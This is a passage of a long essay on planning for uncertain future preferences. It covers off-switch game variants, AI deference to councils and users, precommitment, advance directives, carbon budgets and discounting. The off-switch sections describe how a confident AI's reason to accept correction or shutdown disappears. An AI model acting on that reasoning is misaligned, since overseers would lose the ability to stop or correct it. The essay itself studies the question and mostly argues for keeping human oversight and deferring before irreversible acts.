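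A council decides enough planning applications for an AI to run this check on the council's current preferences, but the check would not reveal a feature that starts to matter only in year 20. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### When each side knows something different

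In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

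| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only when she has version 2.0, because on version 1.0 the possible crash outweighs the possible gain. Always asking is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. So an assistant that best serves a perfectly rational user will sometimes act without asking her.

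The assistant can solve this simply by telling her which code it has. She can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, which is worth (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can pass on everything it has observed, the person can always make the decision without any loss. But in some of their examples, partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the AI send a slightly longer message, make the AI defer less often.

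A planning AI can't explain thousands of pages of demographic data to a council, but it can report the few facts that would change the decision. It might say that its forecast assumes a rail link that the government hasn't funded. Councillors can then combine this with what they know about the town. If the AI already knows everything relevant that the councillors know, Garber and colleagues' model gives it no reason to ask them.

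### When the reason to defer runs out

Neth's second hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the user, so the assistant is 90% sure that she will like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But she might mishear the question or give the wrong answer to be polite. By the rule used for the town, the assistant should ask only if the chance of a wrong answer is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. However small that chance is, a sufficiently confident AI will conclude that it should not ask.

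Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deference to gathering free information, which a rational agent never has a reason to refuse. Neth points out that the two differ when answers can be wrong. An assistant that defers has to do what the user tells it, while one that only gathers information can ignore her answer. If her answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, listening is worth exactly 40, because the assistant books the hotel whatever she replies, and deferring is worth slightly less. But an AI that only listens doesn't give people a way to stop it.

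Neth also doubts that every AI would want the information. An agent can have reason to avoid even free information if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome or works with ranges of probabilities, or if it isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly.

Neth accepts the reply that an AI with good reason to think people are mistaken should not defer to them, provided the AI's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to make AI systems safe without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly. Once people can make mistakes, the AI's willingness to be stopped depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs are as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

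Designers could instead require the AI to defer on every irreversible decision, whatever its forecast. In the town's year-1 case, with people who err 10% of the time, this rule costs £0.25 million if the AI's forecast is right. But if the AI has misread the residents and the true mean of *D* is −3, committing to housing would lose £3 million on average, compared with £0.25 million for deferring. The rule is worth having if the chance of such a misreading is above about 8%. An AI that knew this chance would already have a wider forecast and might defer without the rule, so the rule mainly protects people from an overconfident AI.

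### Asking today's residents about year 30

All these arguments assume that the person who decides knows what she wants. Today's residents know what they want today, and the AI's forecast for year 30 already starts from those preferences. If preferences follow a random walk and residents now favour housing by £3 million, they will vote for housing, which the AI would have chosen anyway. The vote gives the town its residents' consent but no new information about what people will want in year 30.

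Consent still matters because today's residents will pay for the project and live beside the building works. Many people would object to a council that ignored residents, even if its forecast was excellent. A vote can also show that the AI was wrong about what people want now. But the AI should not cite a vote in 2026 as evidence that the people of 2056 will like the result.

Suppose the homes will open in year 30 and nobody loses anything by deciding later. The gain from deferring then depends on who decides.

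| Who decides | Gain over committing to housing, no mistakes | Gain if they err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Residents today | 0 | −0.30 |
| Residents of year 10 | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| Residents of year 25 | 2.67 | 1.83 |
| Residents of year 30 | 3.03 | 2.13 |

The middle rows are based on the assumption that each group's own preference is the best guide to what people will want in year 30, which is true if preferences follow a random walk but not if they revert to a mean. Suppose the town's preference tends to return to £1 million in favour of housing, with a tenth of any deviation disappearing each year. If the residents of year 10 prefer open land by £5 million, they will vote to keep the meadow, yet the best forecast for year 30 is still a preference for housing of about £0.27 million. The AI should therefore ask people both what they want and what they think their successors will want,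 and tell them how its own forecast differs from their answers.

As a compromise, the town could vote at regular intervals, which would show how quickly preferences are moving and give new residents a say. However, a vote for flats is permanent, while a vote for the meadow lasts only until the next vote. Suppose residents prefer the meadow throughout, but each vote independently has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. If the town votes every five years for thirty years, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six votes approves the flats by mistake. Requiring two successive votes in favour would reduce this to about 5%, but it would also delay the homes by five years if residents did want them.

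Leaving the choice to the people affected uses the most knowledge, but it isn't always clear who they are. When a town considers building flats, the people who would live in them mostly live somewhere else. A vote restricted to current residents leaves them out, and those residents may care more about the view from their homes than about strangers' need for housing. The AI could report an estimate of what the prospective tenants want alongside the vote, but somebody would still have to decide how much that estimate should count.

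### Stand-ins for people who can't be asked

When a decision has to be made before the people it affects can take part, others can speak for them. In Future Design, a research programme associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, people today represent later generations.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the idea in 2015 while preparing a vision for 2060. Some groups of residents spoke for the present, and others imagined living there in 2060. The two sides then negotiated.

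Playing such a part may make people more willing to consider later generations, but they still have to guess what those generations will want, such as whether they would prefer flats or a meadow. In Yahaba, nobody can check the stand-ins' ideas against the residents of 2060 for decades. A council could test stand-ins over a shorter period by having them predict residents' answers five years ahead and then surveying the residents. An AI could also play the part of a future resident, but the council would then be consulting the AI's own forecast.

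The accuracy of stand-ins is easier to test in medicine. When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers can check how well relatives guess by asking people which treatments they would want in imaginary situations and separately asking their relatives to predict the answers.

A *patient preference predictor* would use data about similar people to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing.

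A test of this kind, whether of relatives or of a predictor, measures agreement with what people said while they were well enough to answer. A person who has had a stroke may want something different from what she imagined she would want, and the test can't show how well anyone would guess that. If the town's stand-ins were wrong 30% of the time, they would be just accurate enough for year 30, where the limit on the error rate is 33%, but not for year 10, where it is 23%.

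Some patients would rather have their family decide for them than a computer program, even if the program would be right more often. They might also share L. A. Paul's worry about basing a personal choice on statistics about strangers. A hospital could respect this preference by showing the prediction to the relatives and leaving the decision to them. It would also have to tell them how accurate the prediction is likely to be, or they might defer to it out of habit.

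### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public guidance for its models. One of the guidance's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

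In the new text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against models deciding for themselves what people truly want or what a future society should choose. On this view, a model may consider what a user would want on reflection, for example by pointing out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

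A personal agent that applied that rule to every decision would be too annoying to use, since it would have to ask a vegetarian every week whether she still doesn't eat meat. OpenAI also wants models to use conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend, so the agent can presumably order her usual groceries without asking. Selling her shares because it expects her to want a house would be much harder to justify.

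OpenAI's models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. However, Mowshowitz notes with regret that OpenAI now lets users override the instruction to control and communicate side effects. This change could matter when the side effects fall on someone other than the user, as they would if a developer asked an agent to clear the meadow for a site.

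*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 to guide its Claude models (Shany, 2026), puts more stress on irreversibility. It argues that humanity doesn't have to get everything right in the transition to advanced AI, but does have to avoid mistakes it can't recover from. It advises Claude to look for ways to keep its choices reversible during long tasks, and to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning.

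That last request differs from the off-switch game, in which the AI's reason to accept correction disappears as its confidence grows. It is closer to the fixed rule that would protect the town from a misread forecast. An AI can accept oversight without asking first, by leaving its off switch working and stopping as soon as someone objects. This is fine for a draft plan, which the council can throw away. If the act is irreversible, a veto is useful only beforehand, so the AI has to propose the act and wait.

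Neither company lets the model decide whose interests should prevail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very large scale.

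This is a sensible limit on the power of a company and its models, but only people alive now can give instructions. A council that uses such a model to plan the site can tell it to favour today's voters. The residents of 2056 can't instruct it now, so they will have a say only if the council leaves the decision open for them or appoints someone to speak for them.

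## When is it better to bind later choices in advance?

Leaving a choice open is useful only if the person who eventually makes it is likely to choose well. People who expect that they or their successors will choose badly sometimes limit the choice beforehand, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Precommitment gives up option value, so it needs a good reason.

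### Savers, Sirens and flood plains

The economist Robert Strotz explained in 1955 why a sensible person might want to bind her later choices. Someone who gives extra weight to the present will plan to save part of next year's salary, then spend it when next year comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. She could have predicted this change, and Strotz thought she could either bind herself to the plan or choose the best plan she would actually follow.

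In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used Homer's Ulysses as his main example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a plan can fail even if nobody is weak-willed. Suppose a country would be better off if nobody built on a flood plain, and the government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once people have built homes, defending them is cheaper than letting them flood, so the government will pay after all. Builders know this, so they build anyway. The government's goals never change, yet the country ends up paying for homes and defences it would have been better off without. A law against building on the plain would have prevented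 this.

In each of these cases, somebody can predict a particular later choice and has a reason to side with the earlier plan. The reason is clear for Ulysses, who would otherwise die, and for the government, which would otherwise do worse by its own unchanged goals. It is less clear for the saver, because her impatient self might be right. Economists usually side with her patient self, partly because she would agree with it about that year's spending at almost any other time.

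The town's forecast for year 30 provides no such reason. It gives a 39% chance that residents will prefer open land, but nothing suggests that those residents would be mistaken. If the town committed to housing to stop them, it would lose an option worth £3.03 million.

### A minimum level of saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how far people should bind themselves when they expect both temptation and new information. In their model, a person will divide a sum of money between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. When the time comes, she maximises

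θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where *U* and *W* give the value of spending and saving. θ stands for how much she needs or wants to spend, which might be high if her boiler breaks. β, which is at most 1, measures temptation. If it is 0.7, she gives her savings only 70% of the weight that she thinks beforehand they deserve. Her earlier self wants to maximise the average of θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*).

In the model only she can observe θ, so she can't sign a contract that releases extra money only for real needs. Any freedom she keeps to pay for a broken boiler also lets her spend on a whim. She should keep all her freedom if she expects no temptation, and give it all up if she is certain what she will need. When she expects temptation and is unsure what she will need, the best arrangement includes a minimum level of saving. Under fairly broad conditions, she should be completely free to choose how much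 to save above that minimum.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A woman will receive £20,000. The amount she should spend at once, in her own calm judgment, is equally likely to be anything from £4,000 to £16,000. She knows she will want to spend £2,000 more than that. Suppose the harm from a mistake is the square of its size in thousands of pounds, so overspending by £2,000 counts as 4.

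1. If she leaves herself free, she always overspends by £2,000, and the average harm is 4.
2. If she commits to spending exactly £10,000, the average harm is 12, because her real needs will often be far from £10,000.
3. If she only limits her spending, she should set the limit at £16,000 or less, since she will never really need more than that.
4. The best limit is £14,000. It restricts her only when her real need is above £12,000. Those needs average £14,000, so the limit is right on average in the cases where it applies. She then saves at least £6,000, and the average harm falls to 3.1.

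The table shows how the answer changes with the spread of her real needs.

| Real needs (£ thousand) | Best minimum saving | How often it restricts her | Harm if free | Harm if fully bound | Harm with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 10 | Always | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 to 13 | 9 | 67% | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 to 16 | 6 | 33% | 4 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 0 to 20 | 2 | 20% | 4 | 33 | 3.5 |

It is therefore better to leave more freedom when tastes could vary more widely, and to set stricter limits when temptation is stronger. If she expected to overspend by £4,000 in the third case, the best minimum would rise from £6,000 to £8,000.

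Amador and colleagues prove a similar result for someone with only two possible tastes. She should give up all her freedom if β is no greater than the lower θ divided by the higher one. Suppose β is 0.7. If θ will be either 0.9 or 1.1, the ratio is 0.82 and she should bind herself completely. Temptation would make her spend as freely when her need is small as she should when it is large, so no one could infer her need from her spending. If θ will be either 0.6 or 1.4, the ratio is 0.43 and she should let her spending vary.

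If strong needs become rare quickly enough, it is better to rule out some moderate levels of spending as well as setting a minimum. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original results by showing that the best plan can include deliberate waste, such as a penalty that benefits nobody, even for people with the most urgent needs.

Whether to bind later choices also depends on how common extreme needs are. Amador and colleagues mostly assume an upper limit on need, so some requests are certainly too large. Without a limit, it can be best to leave the person completely free, because even an enormous request may reflect a real need. This is a problem for an AI that sets limits from a preference forecast, because forecasts are least reliable in extreme cases.

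Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments that want to spend more than citizens would like, with a spending cap in place of a minimum level of saving. Halac and Yared extend the reasoning to needs that persist from year to year.

### When a covenant is worth having

The same trade-off applies to land. Suppose residents are expected to value open land at another site £3 million more than housing, with the same spread as before. A covenant would keep the site open permanently. Without one, the council will decide when the year comes, knowing exactly what residents want. But the council could sell the land and spend the money before the next election, so it acts as if housing were worth more to residents than it is.

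The covenant is better only if this bias is large enough.

| Use begins in | Smallest bias that justifies a covenant |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | £1.1 million |
| Year 10 | £6.6 million |
| Year 30 | £14.4 million |

A biased council will sometimes build when residents would rather keep the land open. But when the forecast is vague, there is also a good chance that residents will strongly want homes, which a covenant would prevent. The vaguer the forecast, the worse the council's predicted lapse in judgment has to be to justify binding its later choices.

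The town may be able to remove the temptation instead, for example by putting the money from any sale into a fund that only later councils can spend. If this worked perfectly, the council would build exactly when residents wanted housing, and the choice would be worth £1.30 million in year 10.

### Who pays for commitment and who pays for flexibility

Someone who plans to wait for a larger reward but then takes a smaller one may have given in to temptation or reacted sensibly to uncertainty. Casari (2009) tried to separate these explanations in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*. People who expect temptation should pay to remove a future option, while those who expect to learn something should pay to keep one. Many people chose commitment, which favours the temptation explanation. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Casari (2006) reported demand for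 both commitment and flexibility, and found that two-thirds of participants did not fit the standard model, in which people discount at a constant rate.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about privacy. He offered 357 Americans either a $7 Starbucks voucher, with their name and favourite drink published on a website, or a $5 voucher that kept both private. Participants could choose immediately or a week later, after learning more about the website, and the voucher arrived on the same date either way. In one group, waiting to choose cost $1, and 14.4% waited anyway, which Cofone treats as demand for flexibility. In another, choosing immediately cost $1, and 10% still chose the private voucher immediately, which he treats as demand for commitment.

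Those figures represent only 17 and 12 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Another 35 people gave up $1 to choose the public voucher immediately. That didn't protect them from the temptation to sell their privacy, so some of the 12 may also have just wanted to get the decision over with. Cofone puts more weight on the rise in the share who waited, from 22% to 61%, when choosing immediately cost $1. But someone who didn't care when she chose would also have waited for the extra dollar.

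Neither study justifies a general assumption about what users want. An AI should find out whether a particular user expects to be tempted or to learn something, and the answer may be different for her savings than for her privacy.

### Treatment decisions made in advance

An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if she could no longer decide for herself. It is useful as a forecast only if her preferences are reasonably stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Changes often followed shifts in health, mood or understanding of the illness.

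This doesn't show that half of all directives are out of date, because Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, and studies that asked more often found more change. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference for or against a treatment but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ. If they ask seven times, the most in any of the studies, the chance is 52%. Among the better studies, Murali and colleagues found no association between instability and length of follow-up, which suggests that much of the change was temporary fluctuation rather than drift.

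Some goals may also be steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a small study of frail older people, only 61% gave stable answers about whether extending life was important. At least 80% gave stable answers about each of five other goals, including comfort and independence. The review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that choices about specific treatments do not always reflect a patient's underlying values. A directive that explains those values may therefore be a better guide than a list of treatments.

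Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes instead of relying on documents. This is sensible when the patient can still take part in the decision. Otherwise her family has to decide, and a directive may be the best evidence of what she wanted.

### Self-binding in bipolar disorder

A self-binding directive goes further, because it tells doctors to treat a person even if she refuses at the time. The Netherlands has had a legal procedure for this since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

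Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. About 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% were against it. One supporter wrote that a directive "gives back the power to me". Of the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking.

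Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half raised practical problems, such as a plan going out of date because its writer had changed her mind, and 40% thought their wishes while ill were valid too. One respondent said mania made her happy and productive, and that a psychiatrist would probably press her to agree to treatment for it. The United Nations committee on disability rights goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment.

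The survey probably doesn't measure support accurately. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But the survey shows why self-binding suits this illness. Severe episodes tend to recur, so people can forecast from experience how they will think during one. People also usually recover, and can then say whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive.

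### Margo and her earlier wishes

There is no such chance with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed her days although she remembered little of them. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness.

Dworkin thought they should respect it. He distinguished between *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music, and *critical interests*, which concern what makes a whole life good. He thought Margo could still enjoy things but could no longer judge her life as a whole, so her earlier judgment should still apply. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued in 1995 that people sign such documents knowing little about what dementia will be like for them, and that many care less than Dworkin assumed about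 keeping their lives consistent. She concluded that doctors should give priority to the patient's present interests.

Margo's reason for signing matters. If she expected dementia to make her miserable, her forecast was wrong and the document has lost its main justification. If she thought dementia would be a bad end to her life even if she was content, her happiness doesn't refute her, and the dispute about which self has authority remains. In practice, Dresser's view seems safer when the document gives no reason, because treating Margo leaves time to learn more about what she wanted, while letting her die is irreversible.

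### Britain's carbon budgets

A country can also try to bind its later governments. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years before it begins. Ministers can depart from the level an independent committee recommends, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains. On 24 June 2026 the House of Commons voted 332 to 94 for the seventh budget, which allows emissions of 535 million tonnes for 2038–42, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026).

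Katie White, the minister who opened the debate, warned of the temptation to "postpone difficult decisions for another Parliament, another Government or another generation" (Westminster Brief, 2026). This system could prevent such delay. Like the minimum saving, a carbon budget limits the total but lets later governments decide how to stay within it. The government of 2040 can choose between more heat pumps and fewer flights according to what voters want then.

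But a later parliament can repeal the Act, and support for it has become partisan. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported the seventh carbon budget, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, reports that the Conservatives have promised to repeal the Act if they win a majority. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Labour chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" focused on low bills. The campaign group VoteClimate, in *Budget 2026* (2026), took this as a sign that the new Burnham government was indifferent to the climate crisis.

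The Act still makes some reversals harder. A government can't quietly miss its targets, because campaigners can take it to court, and the High Court ruled against official climate plans in 2022 and 2024. But the Act can't stop a government from openly repealing it. The government statement *Energy security jobs and investment boost through climate action* describes setting the budget early as a signal to investors. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that this signal depends on how confident investors are that the law will last. Suppose a clean steelworks would gain £30 million if the budgets survive and lose £20 million if they don't. A company that cares only about the average outcome will build it only if it thinks the budgets have more than a 40% chance of surviving.

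### The German climate order

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used limits on emissions to protect people's future freedom. A 2019 law required the country to cut emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, but did not say clearly enough what would happen after that. Several of the people who challenged the law were young enough to live with the consequences.

The court reasoned that almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly, and that Germany could emit only a limited amount more if it was to help keep warming within the agreed limits. The law allowed the country to use most of that amount by 2030. Later governments might then have to make cuts so abrupt that they would restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The court let the 2030 target stand but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after that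 date. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, set one of 88% for 2040 and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

The court only had to assume that people in 2040 will want to heat their homes, travel and build, and that sudden cuts would make this harder. It didn't need to know how else they will want to live. It also relied on the rights of people already alive, because it held that people not yet born have no individual rights under the German constitution. The state still has a duty to protect the natural foundations of life for them.

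A critic could reply that cheap clean technology might make later cuts easy, in which case people would have lost money and freedom to the early limits for little benefit. As with the clean plant and the reef, whether to set early limits depends on how large each irreversible loss would be.

### Can one generation bind the next?

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation has the right to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that long. In the town described earlier, with adults spread evenly from 18 to 77, the same reasoning would allow about 30 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, and that laws with a fixed end would make property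 and contracts insecure as their expiry date approached.

Elster later argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often bind people other than those who write them. Ulysses chose to have himself tied up, but a council that puts a permanent covenant on a meadow mostly restricts later residents who never agreed to it. The council can't claim to be protecting those residents from a lapse merely because they might want something different.

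The objection is much weaker against limits on what the present generation may take. Later people will live with the effects of emissions whether or not there is a law, and a parliament can repeal a carbon budget far more easily than it can remove carbon dioxide from the air. The German order mainly stopped today's voters from leaving the hardest cuts to later generations. Where a rule does restrict later people, much of Jefferson's complaint can be met by giving it an expiry date, as in the ten-year covenant suggested earlier for the meadow.

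### Commitments an AI could make

An AI could bind its own conduct in similar ways. Its promise alone would be a weak commitment, because the developer can retrain or replace the AI, so each limit needs something outside the AI to enforce it.

| Commitment | Lapse it guards against | What could enforce it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before any irreversible step | Acting on an overconfident forecast | A bank or planning system that requires a person's approval | The people affected, or someone with authority to act for them |
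| Avoid steering preferences that it also forecasts | Making people easier to please or predict | Outside audits that compare users with and without the feature | The developer, after public notice and outside review |
| Keep a choice open until a set date | Pressure to settle the matter early | A contract or covenant | The people affected, on that date |
| Uphold a limit that a user sets for herself | A craving or a moment of panic | A block on certain purchases | The user, after a waiting period |

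A waiting period helps distinguish a passing fluctuation from drift. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to drop her limit on fast food, and there is an 80% chance that she has a craving and a 20% chance that she has changed her mind. If nine in ten cravings pass each day, and she still wants to drop the limit tomorrow, the chance of a real change rises to 71%. If she still wants to after two days, it is 96%. The assistant can then follow a simple rule, such as ending the limit if she still wants that after two days, without judging her state of mind. She should be able to tighten the limit immediately, unless that would be hard to undo.

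Alice could also ask for a looser limit, such as two takeaways a month. This would allow for birthdays and bad days that she can't predict, much as the minimum saving allows for a broken boiler.

The AI should not decide on its own that a user is having a lapse. If it could ignore a refusal whenever it forecast that the user would later regret it, it could treat any disagreement as a symptom. Similarly, twelve people in Gergel and colleagues' survey worried that doctors might enforce a directive before its writer had lost the ability to decide. The user should specify in advance what triggers the commitment, and when the stakes are high, an independent person should confirm that the trigger has occurred. No commitment should prevent people from stopping the AI, even if they once asked it to carry on regardless. Stopping partway through some tasks can do harm, so the AI should agree on a safe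 way to stop before it starts.

The AI needs to record when each limit ends, along with the user's reason for it. For example, a cap on spending might end when the user pays off a mortgage. If a limit has no obvious end, such as a rule based on a general dislike of debt, the AI should ask the user about it every year or so.

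## Should an AI give less weight to preferences that lie further off?

The remaining way to respond to a vague forecast is to discount later benefits. Governments do this routinely, and an AI that helped to plan a town would probably take its discount rate from official guidance. Some discounting is well justified, but doubt about what people will want is a poor reason for it, because that doubt is about how large the benefit will be, and a forecast can account for it directly.

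### The Ramsey formula

Britain's Treasury publishes the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public projects. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, explain that its discount rate, *r*, came from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg + L

| Part of the rate | Reason for discounting | Value in the Green Book before the review |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Impatience: people want a benefit sooner even if it is no larger | 0.5% |
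| μg | Growing wealth: an extra pound does less for someone richer | 1 × 2% = 2% |
| L | A catastrophe may prevent the benefit from ever arriving | 1% |
| r | All three together | 3.5% |

The middle term comes from two assumptions. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, so after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times what it is today. The value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power μ, so at μ = 1 someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from it. A pound in year *t* therefore brings e^(−μ*gt*) times as much welfare as a pound today. Multiplying this by e^(−δ*t*) for impatience and e^(−*Lt*) for the chance that no catastrophe happens gives e^(−*rt*).

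Of the three terms, only δ treats later welfare as less important. The wealth term lowers the weight of a later pound because the pound does less good, and L lowers it because the good may never happen. (Taken literally, a 1% yearly risk leaves a 37% chance that a benefit due in a century arrives at all.)

*The only ethical argument for positive delta*, by Mogensen, says that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected the special reasons people have to favour those closest to them. A parent may put her own children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its children before its remote descendants. Parfit objected that such ties don't excuse grave harm to anyone and can't justify a weight that shrinks towards nothing. Mogensen defends the argument against both objections. Even if he is right, this reason to discount rests on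 later people being more distant relations, so it would apply equally if an AI could forecast their tastes perfectly.

The formula has no term for doubt about tastes because it uses the same tastes for every generation. Freeman and Groom recommend that the discount rate reflect only timing and the risk that comes from a project's benefits rising and falling with general prosperity. They recommend that analysts put everything else into their estimate of the benefits. They add 1% to the rate for an ordinary project and subtract 0.5% for one that helps most in very bad times, such as preparing for a pandemic. On that reasoning, doubt about how much residents will value a meadow raises the rate only if they are likely to value it most when they are well off.

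### What discounting changes in the town

Suppose housing on the site would be worth £13 million to the residents of year 30 and open land £10 million. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a pound in year 30 counts for 36p today, so housing is worth £4.6 million and open land £3.6 million. At 7%, they are worth £1.7 million and £1.3 million. Housing is 30% ahead at both rates because the AI multiplies both values by the same number, so choosing a discount rate doesn't help it predict which use residents will prefer in year 30.

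The discount rate does matter if the town has to pay something today. Suppose the homes will need a larger sewer, and the town can lay it only now, before resurfacing the road, for £1.15 million. At 3.5%, housing's £3 million advantage in year 30 is worth £1.07 million today, so the sewer isn't worth laying. At 3%, the advantage is worth £1.24 million, so the town should lay the sewer.

The discount rate can also determine which use of land is better when the uses pay off at different times. If flats would be worth £6 million in year 10 and nothing afterwards, and a wood planted now would be worth £10 million in year 50, the wood is better at any discount rate below about 1.3% a year. An AI that raised its rate because it was unsure what people would want in year 50 would be more likely to choose the flats. But if £10 million is its average forecast, the chance that people will value the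 wood more than that already offsets the chance that they will value it less.

### Cowen and Parfit on uncertainty

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. The two thousand years in between don't make the death matter less. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's day would count for as much as about 440 million deaths now.

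They agreed that predictions about the distant future are more often wrong. But they thought planners who discount for this reason confuse the claim that a distant effect is less likely to happen with the claim that it matters less if it does. A planner should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. That probability often falls with time, but a single yearly discount rate will be wrong for most outcomes, since a fashion may pass in a year and plutonium will stay dangerous for many thousands of years. If the planner has already used the right probabilities, discounting for uncertainty counts the same uncertainty twice. Parfit had earlier argued that effects on the far side of the world are often harder to predict too, but nobody proposes to give them less weight for each mile of distance.

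Even so, discounting is common. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* describes the social discount rate as a widely used way to manage many of the uncertainties in climate policy and to simplify difficult questions about what the effects are and how much they matter.

Economists have a good way to handle the risk that some event, such as everyone leaving the town, will make the whole plan pointless. If the chance of such an event is a constant *h* each year, the effect is like adding *h* to the discount rate, as with an option that may expire. With *h* at 0.5%, the plan has an 86% chance of still mattering in year 30, and housing's expected advantage falls from £3 million to £2.6 million. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate based on probability, partly in reply to Parfit, on the grounds that a rational planner should allow for outcomes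 that don't depend on her model. Nobody can list everything that might make a thirty-year plan irrelevant, so a small general allowance is a reasonable substitute.

Cowen and Parfit could accept this, because *h* is a probability. The same reasoning doesn't extend to vague tastes. Both uses of the site become worthless if everyone leaves, whereas if tastes change, housing may turn out to be worth more or less than the AI expected. Vaguer tastes widen the spread of *D* but leave its mean at £3 million, so there is no average loss for a discount rate to represent.

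### Discounting evidence instead of welfare

In the town's forecast, what residents want today should often count for less the further ahead the AI looks. When present preferences predict later ones less well each year, the best forecast moves from today's value towards the long-run average, in line with the correlation formula given earlier. The AI still gives full weight to the welfare of the residents of year 30. It discounts today's survey as evidence of what would serve them, because the survey covers other people, or the same people when they were younger.

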